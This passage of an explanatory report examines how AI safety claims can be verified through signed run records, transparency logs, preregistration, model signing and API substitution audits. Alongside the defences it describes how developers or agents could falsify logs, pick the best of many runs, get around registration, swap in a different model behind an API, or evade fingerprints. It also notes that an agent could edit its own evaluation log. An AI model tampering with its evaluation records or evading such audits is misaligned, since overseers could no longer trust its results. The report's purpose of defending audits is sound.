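A claim marked for review may still be true. GPT-5's card includes several other tests of the same ability, and in one of them the model solved only 2% of a set of research problems that had each delayed a team at OpenAI for more than a day. The conclusion that GPT-5 couldn't do a researcher's job might still hold without SWE-bench Verified.

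Rescoring requires a verdict for each item. If an auditor finds that 40 of the 2,000 prompts in the invented test were harmless and wrongly included, the corrected refusal rate could be anywhere from 93.9%, if the model refused all 40, to 95.9%, if it answered them all. The developer can work out the exact figure from the run record in minutes, but a reader who has only the system card can't narrow the range.

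Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page is now labeled "Flawed", which is a simple version of a status field. People who look up the benchmark can see the label, but someone reading an old system card won't, because no registry connects the card to the page.

### Can software check the links?

Checking hundreds of claims by hand is slow, so developers may want AI to help. In *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, Chen, Yu and Wang (2026) gave an AI agent 2,335 claims, each with a packet of evidence. The agent classified the evidence as supporting the claim, contradicting it, insufficient or mixed. Any claim not classified as supported went back to the author for review.

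| Correct verdict | Claims | Agent's correct answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supported | 900 | 605 (67%) |
| Contradicted | 622 | 502 (81%) |
| Insufficient evidence | 621 | 428 (69%) |
| Mixed evidence | 192 | 44 (23%) |
| All | 2,335 | 1,579 (67.6%) |

The agent did much better than calling every claim supported, which would have been right 38.5% of the time. It sent back 1,270 of the 1,435 claims with a problem and missed the other 165. It also sent back 295 of the 900 supported claims.

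Consider a system card with 100 claims, 20 of which have inadequate evidence. At these rates, the agent would send back about 44 claims, 18 of which would have a real problem, and it would miss two others. A human reviewer could start with those 44 and save a lot of time, but publishing the other 56 as verified would be unwise.

The agent may do worse on real system cards. The claims in the study came from three collections of general fact-checks, climate claims and scientific claims, and the agent received evidence that somebody had already selected. To check a safety claim, it might have to find the right run among hundreds, recalculate a score from thousands of rows and decide whether the result justifies a conclusion about risk. Accuracy was about 85% on scientific claims but only 59% on climate claims, many of which required combining several pieces of evidence. Claims about danger thresholds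 also combine several tests, often with conflicting results, and the agent was least accurate when the evidence was mixed. The collections are also public, so the underlying model may have seen some of the answers in training.

An ordinary program can do part of the job more reliably. It can recompute the hashes in the claim record, count the 1,880 refusals and alert the reviewer if anyone changes the sentence in the card.

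## How could the records be falsified, and what do signatures and public logs prevent?

Software can confirm that a run record matches the hash in a claim, but the match means little if someone falsified the record first. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an internet standard for signed records, list falsified test results among the threats to ordinary software. For the invented test in which a model refused 94% of 2,000 harmful prompts, the main threats are these:

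| Threat | Who could do it | Link affected | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing awkward prompts before the run | A tester | Prompt set | A hash of the prompt file, published beforehand |
| Editing a log | An employee or intruder | Run record | A signature made as soon as the run ends |
| Inventing a log | The developer | Run record | An outside observer, a rerun or a secure enclave |
| Backdating a plan or result | The developer | Any dated file | An independent timestamp |
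| Dropping unfavourable runs | The developer | Aggregate score | Public registration of every run before it starts |
| Showing readers different records | The developer or the operator of a public log | Any published file | Independent witnesses |
| Stealing a signing key | An outsider or former employee | Any signed file | A public log that the key's owner monitors |

A developer could also test one model and release another, so evidence about the weights themselves is needed. An agent with write access to its own evaluation log could alter it, so evaluators should store records where the agent can't change them.

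### Signatures and timestamps

If an employee changes 60 verdicts after the developer has signed the log, the signature no longer matches and any reader can tell. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes an earlier attack, in which an insider changes a score after a model produces it but before anyone records it. A signature added later would be valid for the false score, so the harness should sign each result as soon as it has one.

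The developer holds the signing key, so it can still sign a false log. Someone who steals the key can do the same in the developer's name until the developer notices and warns people not to trust the key.

A signature doesn't prove when a file was signed, because the signer supplies the date. A developer could write the pass mark for a test in June, after seeing the results, and date the file March. The usual remedy is a timestamp authority, an independent service that receives a file's hash, adds the current time and signs the two together. This shows that the file existed by that time, unless the authority backdated the timestamp. Some services make backdating harder by including each timestamp's hash in the next one and publishing the latest hash somewhere hard to alter, such as a newspaper.

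A timestamp shows only that a file existed by a certain date, so an old file can still get a new timestamp. To show that a record is recent, the signer can include a number that nobody could have predicted, such as a value from a randomness beacon, a network that publishes a new random value every few seconds.

### How a transparency log works

A transparency log is a public list whose operator can add entries but can't change or remove them without detection. Most use a Merkle tree, which condenses any number of records into one hash. Suppose a log holds eight run records. The software hashes each record to get hashes A through H, then hashes A and B together to get AB, and continues in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left.

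```
                  root
              /          \
         ABCD              EFGH
        /    \            /    \
      AB      CD        EF      GH
     /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
    A    B  C    D    E    F  G    H
```

Changing one comma in the fourth record would change D, and therefore CD, ABCD and the root. The operator regularly signs the current root and the number of records. This signed summary is called a checkpoint.

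Suppose a system card cites the fourth record, and a reader wants to confirm that it is in the log. The operator sends her an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes C, AB and EFGH. She then does the following:

1. Hash the record to get D.
2. Combine C and D to get CD.
3. Combine AB and CD to get ABCD.
4. Combine ABCD and EFGH, and compare the result with the signed root.

She needs only three hashes and never sees the other seven records. Each extra hash doubles the number of records the proof can cover, so a log of about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576) needs twenty, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The log doesn't have to contain the records. Birkholz and colleagues allow a signer to register a statement about a file's hash if the file is too large or sensitive to share, as a set of harmful prompts might be.

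A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. If the reader saved the root when there were four records, she has ABCD. Now that there are eight, the operator sends her EFGH, and she checks that ABCD and EFGH combine to give the new root. If the operator had altered the second record in the meantime, the first half of the tree would no longer produce ABCD, and the operator could not find a hash that made the calculation work. For a log of a million records, this proof needs at most 21 hashes.

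### Certificate Transparency and Rekor

The best-known system of this kind protects websites. A browser trusts a bank's site because a company called a certification authority has signed a certificate for it. If an authority makes a mistake, or hackers break into it, an impostor could get a certificate in the bank's name. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes a scheme in which authorities submit their certificates to public logs, and the bank watches the logs for certificates it never requested. The logs make a false certificate much easier to detect, though they can't prevent one from being issued.

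Certificate authorities have a strong reason to take part, because the plan is for browsers eventually to refuse any certificate that isn't in a log. A log of safety tests would need a similar rule, such as a regulator or large customer disregarding unlogged results. Missing test results would also be harder to detect than false certificates. The bank can find a false certificate in the log, but if a developer left out an unfavourable run, nobody outside the company would know to look for it.

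Rekor is a public log of software signatures run by the open-source project Sigstore. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes Rekor's purpose as ensuring that nobody can produce a signature and then hide it. If readers accept only logged signatures, someone who signs with a stolen key has to leave a public entry, which the key's owner can find with monitoring software.

A developer could use Rekor for run records today, since it accepts the hash of any file. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the log returns an inclusion proof on upload, which the user should keep with the file. In v2, timestamps come from a separate service, and users can choose one that Sigstore doesn't run. Version 2 has been available since October 2025, but Sigstore has kept the old version as the default because the change would disrupt existing software. With either version, the developer still needs to keep the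 record itself, because without it the entry shows only that a file with that hash once existed.

A developer can also log a false record. Birkholz and colleagues accept that transparency can't stop a dishonest signer, but argue that it makes the signer accountable. If someone discovers the falsehood, the developer can add a correction but can't quietly withdraw the original.

### Witnesses

A dishonest operator could keep two trees, showing the regulator one that includes an embarrassing run and everyone else one that omits it. Each tree would pass its own consistency checks. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this problem and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party unless something else protects them.

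Independent witnesses are meant to protect readers from logs that are altered or shown differently to different people. A witness is a computer that stores the last checkpoint it signed for each log. When it receives a new checkpoint, it checks the consistency proof and signs only if the log has grown without changes to earlier entries. One honest witness is enough to show that a log is append-only, but readers need several to be confident that everyone sees the same log.

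Suppose readers accept a checkpoint only if 10 of 15 witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting versions would need 20 signatures, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that trusted custodians are running 15 purpose-built devices. One team, TrustFabric, is responsible for the whole network, so these witnesses are less independent than 15 from separate organisations would be. Transparency.dev wants other organisations to join.

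Witnesses never check what the entries contain, so they would sign a checkpoint for a log full of invented test results. Software engineer Filippo Valsorda says newer logs improve on Certificate Transparency by protecting better against split views and by having users' software check an inclusion proof instead of relying on a signed promise to include the entry.

### The best of ten runs

All these methods protect a record once it exists, but none of them affects which records a developer chooses to publish. Suppose the invented model's true refusal rate is 93%, and the developer tests it ten times, drawing 2,000 fresh prompts each time. The scores will vary by chance:

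```
standard error       = √(0.93 × 0.07 / 2,000)  ≈ 0.0057
expected best of ten ≈ 0.93 + 1.54 × 0.0057    ≈ 0.939
```

The standard error of 0.57 points is the typical size of the chance variation in one run. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best run will show about 93.9% on average. There is roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one of the ten reaches 94%. The developer publishes the best run with its hash, signature, timestamp and inclusion proof. All four are valid, and the model really did give all 2,000 answers.

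An error of 0.9 points can decide whether a model passes. If the pass mark were 93.5%, this model would pass a single test about 20% of the time, but it would pass at least once in ten attempts about 90% of the time. The effect is larger in small tests. With 200 prompts per run, the best of ten runs would average about 95.8%.

Developers can gain much more by changing the test between runs. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran a simulation to test whether language models show anchoring, a human tendency to be swayed by an arbitrary number. She varied the model, the prompts, the treatment of outliers and other choices to produce 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some showed strong anchoring, some none, and some the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and present the result as robust.

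### 27 private variants

Chatbot Arena is a well-documented case of selective publication. Visitors to the site put a question to two unnamed AI models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers could test many private variants and publish only their preferred variant's score. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories.

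Singh and colleagues then tried it themselves by entering two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated larger numbers of variants, but the paper reports the results inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

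LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation, and estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. The two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. LMArena also said that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter several variants.

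The margins overlap, so the 17-point gap could be chance. That doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who publishes the higher of two scores benefits from chance. The organisers argue more convincingly that a lucky score drifts back towards the true one as new visitors keep voting after a model's release. A refusal rate in a system card isn't corrected this way, since the developer usually publishes it once.

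Singh and colleagues recommended permanently publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. The organisers only partly followed this advice. Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several unreleased variants and see the results privately. The site marks the released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer can withdraw an unreleased model during testing, but nobody can stop the test of a public model, so developers can't avoid a bad score for a public model by ending its test early.

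The case shows that large companies test many variants when the rules allow it, but it doesn't show that developers select their safety results in the same way. Outsiders discovered the scale of this testing only because it took place on a public website, whereas most safety tests take place on a developer's own computers.

### Registering the plan and every run

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem, and their main remedy is preregistration, or publishing a study's plan before collecting the data. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now has more than half a million entries. Psychologists adopted the practice after a large project repeated published studies and got statistically significant results in 36% of them, compared with 97% of the originals. Vaccaro cites evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. Less selective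 reporting would produce this pattern, although more careful researchers may also be more likely to preregister.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), itself a preregistered study, calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in safety evaluation. A plan for the invented test would specify the checkpoint, prompts, judge model, treatment of partial answers and errors, number of runs and pass mark. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that red-teamers also register the types of harm they will look for and how rare a failure they aim to detect. A developer can keep a sensitive plan secret by publishing only its hash.

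Some developers may resist because they can't foresee every result. Reed and colleagues suggest a looser version for biological and chemical tests, where a developer publishes examples of results that would indicate higher risk and may revise them later. Readers could at least see that the developer had changed its mind.

A plan alone doesn't show how many times the developer carried it out, so each run needs its own entry as well. *Inference for Reasoning Models*, whose advice on record-keeping suits this purpose, recommends creating the run record at launch, adding the files' hashes at the end and citing the run's ID beside the published result. In a transparency log, the entries for the invented test might look like this:

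```
4101  Plan P-12 registered: at most 3 runs, pass mark 93.5%
4119  P-12 run 1 started: checkpoint c04d..., prompts 52ab...
4126  P-12 run 1 finished: 93.1%, record 88f0...
4140  P-12 run 2 started: checkpoint c04d..., prompts 6e19...
4141  P-12 run 2 stopped: server failure after 310 prompts
4155  P-12 run 3 started: checkpoint c04d..., prompts 91af...
4163  P-12 run 3 finished: 94.0%, record 7b1e...
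```

A reader can see that the 94% came from the third attempt, that the first attempt failed and that the second never finished. Because the runs are numbered consecutively, a reader can also tell if one is missing, which isn't possible with the random run IDs in Every Eval Ever.

What a score can support also depends on how many times the developer ran the test. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) sets out a protocol for auditing AI research agents in which every audit started uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, even if it never finishes. Suppose the developer wants to claim that the refusal rate is above 93%, with at most a 5% chance of passing a model whose true rate is 93%. If it runs the test once, it needs a score of about 93.9%. If it divides the 5% equally among ten runs, it needs about 94.5% on one of them. A score of 94% would therefore support the claim if it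 came from the only run, but not if it was the best of ten.

### Ways around registration

The simplest way to cheat is to run the test privately, find a version that gives a good result and then register it as a new plan. In her template, Vaccaro asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and to confirm that they haven't started collecting data. She concedes that researchers can lie, but argues that a written declaration makes lying riskier. That risk would deter some people, especially if a former employee could contradict the declaration.

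Economists who use AI models in experiments have questioned whether registration is worthwhile when a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap runs make registration more necessary, because cost no longer discourages people from trying many versions. She is right about the temptation, but cheap runs also make registration easier to evade. It should work better for expensive tests, such as weeks of expert red-teaming, which few companies could secretly repeat ten times.

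A developer could also register many plans and cite only the successful one. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) analyses a similar trick in audits of secret data. Under its NoCherry protocol, a company hashes every item in its dataset and registers the list of hashes with several independent servers. A randomness beacon then produces a value that determines which items the company must reveal, so the company can't choose a flattering sample.

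A 10% sample of the 2,000 verdicts would contain 200. If an employee had altered 60 verdicts, the sample would include at least one of them about 99.8% of the time, and an auditor could compare that verdict with the answer. If the employee had altered only one, the sample would include it 10% of the time.

A company can cheat the protocol by registering the same data several times in different orders and revealing only the sample that looks clean. With ten bad items among 1,000 and a 10% sample, five attempts raise its chance of escaping detection from 35% to 88%. Karamuk and colleagues therefore have the auditor fix a name for the dataset in advance. Each server accepts only one list under that name, and the auditor checks directly with the servers what they hold, so the company can't hide a bad sample as long as at least one server is honest.

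The weak point is identity, because anyone can create a new signing key for free. A company that can choose its own names and keys can start again under a new identity as often as it likes. Karamuk and colleagues plan to use the protocol among invited institutions with one identity each. A register of safety tests would need the same control over identities, and would also have to cover contractors and subsidiaries that might run trial tests for a developer.

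A developer might also stop a run when the early results look bad and blame a server fault. NoCherry counts an incomplete audit as a failure, which removes the incentive but penalises companies whose servers really do fail. A fairer rule for safety tests might require developers to publish the partial results of every stopped run.

Cheating is harder when the developer doesn't have the prompts. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes an exam in which the tasks stay sealed until developers have frozen their models, every model runs in the same harness, and the organisers release the materials afterwards. It argues that sealed tasks and a standard harness still leave room for selective disclosure unless developers commit to a model beforehand. A developer could practise on similar prompts but couldn't take the real exam repeatedly.

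An outsider can also correct a score picked as the best of several runs, even without knowing how many runs the developer hid. She tests the chosen model once on 2,000 new prompts from the same source. Luck in the earlier runs doesn't affect the new test, so a model whose best score in ten runs was 93.9% would score about 93% on average.

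## How can the tested model be tied to the released model, its training data and its code?

An outsider who retests a model on new prompts can correct a lucky score only if it is the same model the developer tested. A product name doesn't guarantee this, because the company can keep the name while changing the weights, system prompt or filters, or publishing a compressed copy.

### The Maverick that nobody could download

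In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena. The announcement, reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, credited the score to an "experimental chat version". Meta had optimised this unreleased version for conversation, which helps to win visitors' votes. AiNews reported that the unmodified Maverick did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

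A Meta spokesperson replied that the company often explores several variants and had now released the open version for others to customise. heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* calls Meta's answers somewhat evasive, but notes that the leaderboard didn't forbid customised models and that Meta had entered this one as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". The leaderboard's organisers, however, said in a statement that Willison (2025) also reproduced that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head votes, added the downloadable model to the site and changed their policies.

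The score was genuine, and a careful reader could trace it to a named version, but that version was not the one Meta released. If Meta had published the hash of the tested weights beside the score, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have seen that their copy had a different hash.

### Moving targets in 2026

Outside testers usually have to start before a model's release, so they may get an unfinished version. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists the checkpoints that Apollo examined for deceptive behaviour. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the dates when testers got access to Claude models. METR (2026) had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol.

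| Model | Outside tester | What the tester received |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Apollo Research | A "near-final checkpoint" |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research | A "representative final checkpoint" |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | Two checkpoints, 12 and 10 days before release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | The final checkpoint and a "railfree" version |

A near-final checkpoint is probably a good guide to the final one. But developers do much of their safety training late, so readers need to know what changed between the two. Calling the checkpoint "representative" of the final model is a judgement by the developer or tester.

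Safeguards can change even later than weights. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that drew prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. This took six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem stopped UK AISI from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI says its external testers confirmed that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks. The evidence about the released safeguards comes from OpenAI, because the independent evidence covers an earlier version.

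Identical weights can also behave differently in different products. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with extra parallel computation for each answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally treats the ordinary model's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, with separate tests where the extra computation might matter. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had got worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and fixed most of the decline by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. A business that uses the same weights with its own system prompt may not get that improvement.

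The model answering the questions can change during a test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Fable 5 handed a task to the weaker Opus 4.8, the switch was recorded in a separate log event and not in the response. A tester who saved only the responses would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. OpenAI also warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. If two cards give different scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reader may not be able to tell whether the test or the model changed.

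### Signing a model's files

Developers who publish weights can sign them so that users can check what they downloaded. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. A program hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature goes in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. For the invented model that refused 94% of 2,000 harmful prompts, the manifest might look like this:

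```
weights          c04d...
configuration    83e1...
tokenizer        19be...
chat template    a3c8...
```

The tokenizer splits text into tokens, and the chat template adds the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

Developers can sign a model with an ordinary long-lived key, but then they have to guard the key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* instead recommends using a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore issues the certificate after the signing program proves the developer's identity through an existing login. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log.

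To check a download, a user runs one command with the model's folder, the signature file and the signer's expected identity. The command recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and confirms that the expected person or program signed the manifest. The user has to supply the identity because an attacker could make a valid signature under his own name.

NVIDIA signs every model version in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF describes a prototype that signs models as their authors upload them to Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site. Checking signatures seems to be less common than signing models. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that operators who download models to run on their servers still have to enforce verification manually.

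Another weakness is that many developers sign only the weights and treat templates and configuration files as code that anyone may edit. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) demonstrates an attack that gets past such a signature by changing the template, and notes that signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack.

A valid signature shows who published the files, but not whether anyone tested them. To link a test to the published files, its run record has to contain the same hashes as the signed manifest. A reader could then see that the hash c04d... appears in both.

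### Quantised copies

People who run a model on their own computer often use a quantised copy, in which each weight is rounded from 16 bits to about 4 so that the model fits in memory. Someone other than the developer usually makes this copy, and the developer's signature doesn't cover it. A signature from the person who made it wouldn't show that the copy matches the original.

A better check is to repeat the rounding from the signed weights and compare hashes. The Linux distribution Debian can rebuild more than 96% of its packages byte for byte, so this kind of check can work at scale for ordinary software. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked for the information needed to repeat the rounding for the 200 most-downloaded collections of quantised models on Hugging Face. Two had no usable weight file. For 148 of the other 198, the original weights and any calibration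 data were available, but none recorded the computing environment that produced the copy, and the file format has no field for it.

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four collections that disclosed more than most. Using only the published information, they could reproduce none of the standard 4-bit files. The missing details were a compiler setting that affects how the processor rounds a multiplication followed by an addition and, for some models, a list of how much to compress each part. With these details, seven of the eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor and five on another. One value of the compiler setting gave the same output on every platform tested and worsened the model's perplexity by only 0.06%. The software's maintainers could make copies much easier to verify by making that value the default.

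An approximate match is a poor substitute for an exact one. Results differ slightly between computers even without tampering, and if a verifier has to accept those differences, an attacker can hide changes among them. Liu and Tsai found that random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could go unnoticed, and more if the verifier allowed for more kinds of computer. A targeted edit escaped their statistical test altogether.

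Rebuilding a 4-bit copy exactly from the original weights shows only that the copy was made from those weights. Rounding the weights can change a model's behaviour, so a claim that the 4-bit copy refuses 94% of harmful prompts needs an evaluation of that copy.

### Models behind an API

None of this helps a customer who uses a model through an API, which sends her prompts to the company's server and returns the answers, because she never receives a file to hash. The company could sign each answer together with the model's version, but Sharif, in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, says that no production system does so. Without proof from the hardware of which model ran, such a signature would show only which version the company claims it used.

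*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls it "model substitution" when a provider covertly runs a different model from the one it advertises. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial Llama services and found that the answers from 11 differed statistically from the reference model's. Some of the 11 may have used quantised weights or unusual settings, so the result doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

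A partial switch is harder to notice. If a company sent a tenth of its traffic to a cheaper model that refused 80% of harmful prompts, the overall refusal rate would fall only from 94% to 92.6%.

Auditors who have their own copy of the claimed model can test statistically whether an API is serving a different one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test in which the auditor generates many answers to a prompt with her copy, scores them and ranks the API's single answer among them. If the models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to land at any rank. Over many prompts, a cluster of very high or low ranks suggests a different model.

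Honest providers complicate such tests because they choose their own temperatures, penalties for repetition and hidden system prompts. A newer method, *API-TAIL* (2026), tries to allow for this. It assumes that an honest provider's settings shift all the answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. The auditor takes these steps:

1. Send 200 prompts to the API and save the answers.
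2. Run the claimed model over each answer and add up how surprising it finds each token.
3. Compare this total with the surprise expected from the model's own answers:

```
score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation
```

4. Find the one temperature that brings the scores as close as possible to zero overall, which removes the shift that all the answers share.
5. Count the answers that still score above 3, and flag the API if there are more than honest settings would produce.

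For example, if total surprise under the model has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 8, an answer with a total surprise of 130 would score 3.75 and count as suspicious.

On 26 apparently honest services, the method raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When a substitute model answered 10% of the requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. An audit cost less than 16 US cents in API charges. The rank-based test detected none of the 10% substitutions after *API-TAIL* calibrated it to tolerate the same variation from honest services, though *API-TAIL* chose the terms of that comparison.

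The failures matter more for safety claims, because a safety auditor will often need to distinguish closely related models, such as checkpoints from before and after a late round of training. This is likely to be the hardest case. In one setting, the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, served from its developer's own platform. *API-TAIL* never detected it at a 10% substitution rate, even with 400 requests, and detected it only 7% of the time at a 25% rate. Models from other families were much easier to detect.

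*AgentProv* uses an agent's choice of tools as the fingerprint, because hidden system prompts had caused text-based tests to wrongly flag honest providers. It distinguished the checkpoints in all 630 pairs evaluated. But someone who knows the test may be able to evade it. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a weaker model imitated another model's fingerprint after extra training.

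For closed models, outsiders don't have the weights that *API-TAIL* needs. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) instead builds a fingerprint from a reference service and compares a reseller's answers with it. Its test models include Claude and GPT models. The comparison can expose a dishonest reseller, but if the reference is the developer's own service, it changes when the developer changes the model. To detect such a change, an auditor would need a fingerprint taken during the original safety tests.

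If a server always gave the same answer to the same prompt, an auditor with the weights could replace these statistics with a direct comparison. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee this. In 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. Servers process requests in batches, and batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers, which affects the rounding. When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical, although the system ran more slowly.

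With deterministic inference of this kind, a trusted auditor could load checkpoint 7, replay a sample of the 2,000 prompts and check that every token matched the run record. She would also need the hidden system prompt, the software version and compatible chips. She could sample the public service in the same way to check whether customers were getting the model that produced the 94%.

### Statements about how a model was made

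Even a perfect match between the tested and released weights leaves their origin unknown. Software engineers record an artefact's origin in signed statements, and in-toto is a common format for them. A statement has a subject, which identifies an artefact by its hash, and a predicate, which describes it. One for the invented model might look like this:

```
subject:    checkpoint-7 (hash c04d...)
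type:       build provenance
predicate:  training job 52 produced it from
            checkpoint-6  77f2...
            safety data   6ab0...
            code          e913...
```

In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion among the developers of the signing tools, ralphbean points out that a model signature, a build record and a list of ingredients can all be in-toto statements with different types of predicate. An evaluation result could be another such statement. A reader's software could therefore collect every statement about c04d... and check them together. The in-toto framework also lets a project's owner specify who may perform each step and in what order, so a verifier can detect a safety-training stage that is missing or was performed by the wrong team.

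How much a build record is worth depends on who could have tampered with it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades this in steps:

| Build level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the artefact was built |
| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record |
| 3 | A hardened service that isolates builds and keeps its signing key out of their reach |

An engineer could type a level 1 record by hand, but to forge a level 3 record she would have to break into the build service. None of the levels requires anyone to repeat the build or check that the code is safe. A frontier developer that trains on its own computers usually controls the build service too, so level 3 could protect the company against a dishonest employee but gives outsiders less protection against the company itself.

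An AI bill of materials lists the components used to build a model. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, began as inventories of software components and now also cover models and datasets. A list for the invented model would name its base model, training datasets and software libraries. If someone found the 2,000 test prompts in one of those datasets, the developer could quickly identify every affected model. Sharif objects that the formats document a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. Signing a list would not prove it complete, because the developer could still leave out an embarrassing dataset.

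### Intel's Atlas

A bill of materials is easier to trust if the training system writes it automatically. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe a prototype from Intel that does this at each stage of a model's life. The work runs inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that the machine's operator can't read or alter. A monitoring program hashes everything that goes in and comes out, records the operations, and signs the record with a key created in the enclave. Each record also includes the hash of the one before:

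| Stage | What the record covers | Earlier record it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Raw data, cleaning steps, finished dataset | None |
| Training | Dataset, code, settings, changes to the weights, finished model | Data preparation |
| Evaluation | Model, test data, results | Training |
| Deployment | Model and the system that runs it | Evaluation |

If, after the model's release, someone removes a dataset from the first record, that record's hash changes and no longer matches the hash stored in the training record. To hide the change, they would have to replace every later record too, and the public log would still hold the originals.

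Atlas also checks each artefact before using it. When the finished dataset arrives for training, a verification service checks that the expected party signed it and that its hash matches the value in the log. The service then checks the enclave's evidence that the cleaning steps ran as planned, and follows the chain back as far as the user's policy requires. If a cloud company had added poisoned examples to the dataset after the cleaning stage, the hash would no longer match and the check would fail.

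Spoczynski and colleagues tried Atlas on two small projects. In one, they adapted BERT, an older language model, to a new task and followed it through to deployment. In the other, they adapted a BGE reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance, using versions built on two language models with about two billion parameters each. Atlas lengthened training by less than 8%, mostly because of the time spent writing the records. Verification time grew in proportion to the model's size, though storing earlier results cut it by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues call these measurements preliminary.

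Both projects started from models that other organisations had trained outside Atlas, so neither chain reaches back to the original training data. Hardware is a bigger obstacle, because the prototype's enclave protects the main processor, while frontier developers do nearly all their training on GPUs. Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledged this gap in support for attesting GPUs and expected newer chips to help. Atlas also assumes that the hardware has no known flaws and that nobody attacks it physically. These are strong assumptions if the developer owns the building and so has physical access to the hardware.

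### Proofs about training

A verifier can also check the training by repeating parts of it, a method Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 and called proof-of-learning. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training, along with the settings and the order of the data. The verifier picks some of the intervals between checkpoints, repeats the training steps in each, and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. This takes much less computation than repeating the whole run. Jia and colleagues tried it on small image classifiers.

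The number of checks depends on how much the developer might have faked. According to Liu and Tsai, the number of random spot-checks needed in general grows in proportion to the total number of pieces divided by the number altered. If a developer had faked 10 of 1,000 intervals, a verifier would have to repeat about 260 to have a 95% chance of hitting at least one. If only one were faked, she would have to repeat 950. Safety training may occupy only a few intervals, so a verifier should probably repeat all of those and sample the rest.

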